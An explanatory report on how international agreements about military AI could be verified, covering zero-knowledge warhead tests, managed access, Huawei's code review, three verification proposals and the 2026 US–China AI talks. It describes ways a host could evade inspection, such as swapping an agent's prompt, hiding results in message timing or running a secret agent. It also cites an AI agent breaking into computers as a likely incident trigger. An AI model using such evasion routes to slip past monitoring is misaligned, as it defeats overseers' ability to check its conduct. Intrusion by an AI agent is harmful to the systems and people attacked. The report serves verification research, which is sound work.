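An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test, based on zero-knowledge proofs, in which the detectors never record the secret if the host is honest. The test is like taking an X-ray on film that already carries the exact negative of the expected image, so a genuine warhead leaves the film blank.

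1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead, which the inspectors might choose at random from missiles in service.
2. The host secretly "preloads" several sets of detectors with the negative, and declares that all the sets are the same. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons make visible bubbles, so there are no electronics to rig.
3. The inspectors decide which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test.
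4. The operators send a beam of neutrons through each warhead into the detectors.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. Every detector should show the same agreed total, apart from random variation.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000, and at one position a genuine warhead lets through 300 neutrons while a fake lets through 450.

| Object | Preload | Neutrons that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
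| Genuine, with the honest preload | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Fake, with the honest preload | 700 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Fake, with a preload made for it | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Genuine, with the preload made for the fake | 550 | 300 | 850 |

To pass off a fake, a host has to prepare one set with 550. But half the time the inspectors will put that set behind the reference warhead and get 850. A host that tries this in ten separate rounds has less than a 0.1% chance of escaping every time.

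The preload must also vary randomly. If it were exactly 700 every time, only the count from the beam, about 300, would fluctuate, and the inspectors could estimate it from the size of the fluctuations. Glaser, Barak and Goldston showed that with a suitably random preload, the total varies in the same way whatever is in the beam.

The method for comparing warheads was tested in computer simulations, and in 2016 researchers at Princeton carried out a physical version that compared arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. But a match proves only that two objects are alike, so a fake warhead will pass if the reference warhead is also a fake. Cryptographic commitments have the same limit, because they can't show that an AI agent was honest when inspectors examined it.

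### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can control what the inspectors see, a practice called managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether banned chemicals or their traces are present, which works like an information barrier. If the state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern by other means.

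A state could similarly redact the part of an AI agent's system prompt that describes war plans and let the inspectors choose, say, 20 of 400 logs to read.

Delay is a bigger problem for inspecting AI than for inspecting chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they can enter the site. Nerve agents leave traces on walls and pipes that are hard to clean away in that time, and inspectors can watch the exits while they wait. But a host could replace an AI system's prompt in the first minute of the wait. Managed access to an AI agent would therefore require the host to have made a commitment to the agent's files before the inspection was requested. Challenge inspections, the strongest form of the chemical procedure, are also untested, since no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

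### Huawei's source code

The closest case in software was a centre that Huawei, a Chinese company, opened in Banbury, England, in 2010 so that engineers could read the company's source code and look for flaws. British phone companies were already using Huawei's equipment. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its few dozen staff needed Britain's highest level of security clearance, and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, helped choose the senior ones.

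In 2013, a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei still had too much influence over the people meant to check it. The government then set up an oversight board, later chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Its members came from the government, the phone companies and Huawei. Each year, outside auditors examined whether the evaluation centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters.

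The board was satisfied in its first few reports, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks to national security. One reason was that the centre could not confirm that the code it had read was the code in British networks. Phone equipment runs a compiled version, which a program produces from the source code. The engineers wanted to compile the source themselves and compare the result with the installed version. But Huawei's way of building software was so complicated that compiling the same source twice could give different files, and the engineers couldn't be sure which differences were harmless.

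The other reason was poor workmanship. In 2019 the board reported that software for one mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, some of them old and known to be unsafe. British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused these defects, but a deliberate flaw in code this poor would be hard to tell from a mistake.

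Weights are easier to match than compiled code, because inspectors can test the same file that the host runs and compare hashes. But if inspectors want to know where the weights came from, they face the same difficulty as with compiled code, because training data and code are roughly equivalent to source code, and repeating a large training run will rarely produce identical weights.

The arrangement ended up depending on a third country, the United States, which in May 2020 cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for future Huawei products because they would have to use other chips. That July the British government banned purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of the year and gave phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

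Huawei accepted a decade of scrutiny because it wanted British customers, and it got no access to British secrets in return. An army gains no customers by letting inspectors examine its AI agent, so a rival would have to offer something else, most likely access to the rival's own agent.

### Three proposals for AI

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and a large group of colleagues led from Oxford, sets out one of the fullest plans for checking AI agreements. The researchers start from the pessimistic assumption that states will use AI for their most sensitive work and that treaties may have to cover that work too. Under their plan, the host's data centre produces cryptographic commitments to everything it computes with, including code and weights. The host later sends encrypted copies to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.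 Computers there check the copies against the commitments, run the inspectors' secret tests, and release only the results.

The commitments could come from the sealed hardware already built into some AI chips. But a state that distrusts the chip's maker can't easily check that hardware, since examining the whole structure of an advanced chip destroys it. The alternative is to enclose the host's chips behind a guarded boundary and put simpler devices on the network cables to hash the traffic. The two states could make those devices together in an older chip factory, or test them thoroughly afterwards. Inspectors would examine the equipment inside the boundary and then monitor it so that nobody could add a hidden connection. Harack and colleagues also want research on data centres in containers, which a military could move to a secret location after inspection.

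They think the network devices might take as little as several months of focused work, and they expect the whole scheme to take a few years. In their ratings, states can't yet verify rules about computations in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even then.

The neutral data centre looks like the hardest part of the arrangement. It would hold copies of both states' models, so it would be an obvious target for their intelligence services and those of other countries. Disconnecting it from the internet would help, but both states would still have to keep staff there.

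RAND researchers have proposed relying on several methods at once. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers":

- security features inside the AI chips
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

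Each layer has to help answer the same four questions: whether the declared models and outputs were produced as the host claims, whether they have the required properties, whether the known data centres were used for anything else, and whether there are hidden data centres. Anyone trying to cheat will target the question with the weakest check, so strong checks on only three of them are not enough.

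Combining the layers helps because they fail for different reasons. If each missed a violation 30% of the time, three independent layers would all miss it less than 3% of the time. But most of the technical layers can't yet stop a determined state. In their summary, Baker and colleagues say these layers depend on further research, and they give no target date. Whistleblowers, interviews and spying are available sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

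The third proposal tries to avoid relying on a chip that both sides have to trust. It has a precedent in the missile treaties. For two decades, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and monitored what left it, without needing to see everything inside. They could X-ray containers large enough to hold a banned missile.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to data centres. Every cable to the outside world passes through a gateway that hashes the traffic, and the inspectors receive only the hashes. Glass splitters, which contain no electronics, copy the light signals to each side's own computers, so the host can use its own chips to check that the hashes are correct and that nothing else is sent to the inspectors.

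The inspectors can later pick any hash and ask for the data behind it. The host sends that data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the calculation without showing the data to the inspectors. If the host has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks will catch it about 96% of the time, however much traffic there is.

A host could also try to smuggle out results in the timing of messages, or in the parts of a network packet that can hold any number. The gateway evens out the timing and fills those parts with random numbers that neither side chose alone. It can't remove results hidden in the requests users send to a model, because those requests are free text.

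The host must keep the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues note that when a model sends its answer one token at a time, each token carries about 200 bytes of overhead. At a million tokens per second, that comes to about 17 terabytes a day.

| Proposal | What inspectors verify | What stays hidden | What is missing | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Whether computations in data centres followed agreed rules | Code, data and weights | A neutral data centre, and network devices or chips that both sides accept | A few years of serious effort |
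| Baker and colleagues | Whether all large-scale AI use followed the rules | Models, data and code | Cable taps, sensors, secure chips and small shared clusters | Depends on research |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Whether declared work matches the traffic | Everything but the hashes, with samples opened only in a secure facility | The gateway, reliable repetition of calculations, and guards against hidden links | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration device |

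### Counting chips and testing agents

These proposals mainly aim to account for computing power. If a state has declared all its big data centres and all the work they do, it can't be training a forbidden model in one of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as currently possible, though it takes a lot of staff and can't be continuous.

Enforcing export controls may give states practice at verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) examines ways of confirming where exported chips are, such as timing how fast they respond to a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than a millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres from the server. This helps catch smugglers but doesn't show what an AI system running on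 the chip will do.

Suppose two rival armies' AI supply agents have each promised to keep fuel convoys away from the border. A full account of the other side's computing power wouldn't show whether its agent will keep the promise. The agent may also use too little computing power to be noticed. Baker and colleagues concentrate on uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, while a supply agent might need a few dozen. They doubt that power sensors or interviews would work well at small scale, because a small system's power use falls within the sensors' margin of error and few people need to know about the system.

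Inspecting one agent doesn't require an account of every chip in the country. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe could test both armies' agents, if the armies also had commitments to the agents' files and evidence that the tested agents send the real orders. Either army could still run a second, secret agent elsewhere, but the convoys are visible from space.

The tests are the weak point of these inspections. Russia and the United States can agree on what a neutron count means, but AI has no comparable measurement, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, and methods for reading a model's internal workings don't yet give evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Baker and colleagues also treat better tests as a separate unsolved problem. Two states could therefore agree that the right agent took the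 right test and still disagree about whether the result shows that it will behave acceptably in a crisis.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The quoted passages describe an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits but do not mention inspection.

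InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be an obvious trigger. He said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

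In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a slightly wider agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could eventually help with inspection, because inspectors need tests that both sides accept, but exchanging methods doesn't require either state to let the other test its models.

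Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

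Even a written promise of human control would be hard to verify. Inspectors could look for an approval step in the software around a military agent, but they would also need to know whether the officer giving approval has time to think or approves whatever the agent recommends. There is no public sign that the two governments have discussed how to verify such a promise.

Trump and Xi also do not appear to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, although the September agreement called for another exchange by then. Their own conversation may have served as that exchange. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department issued its new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,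 tech disputes linger*.
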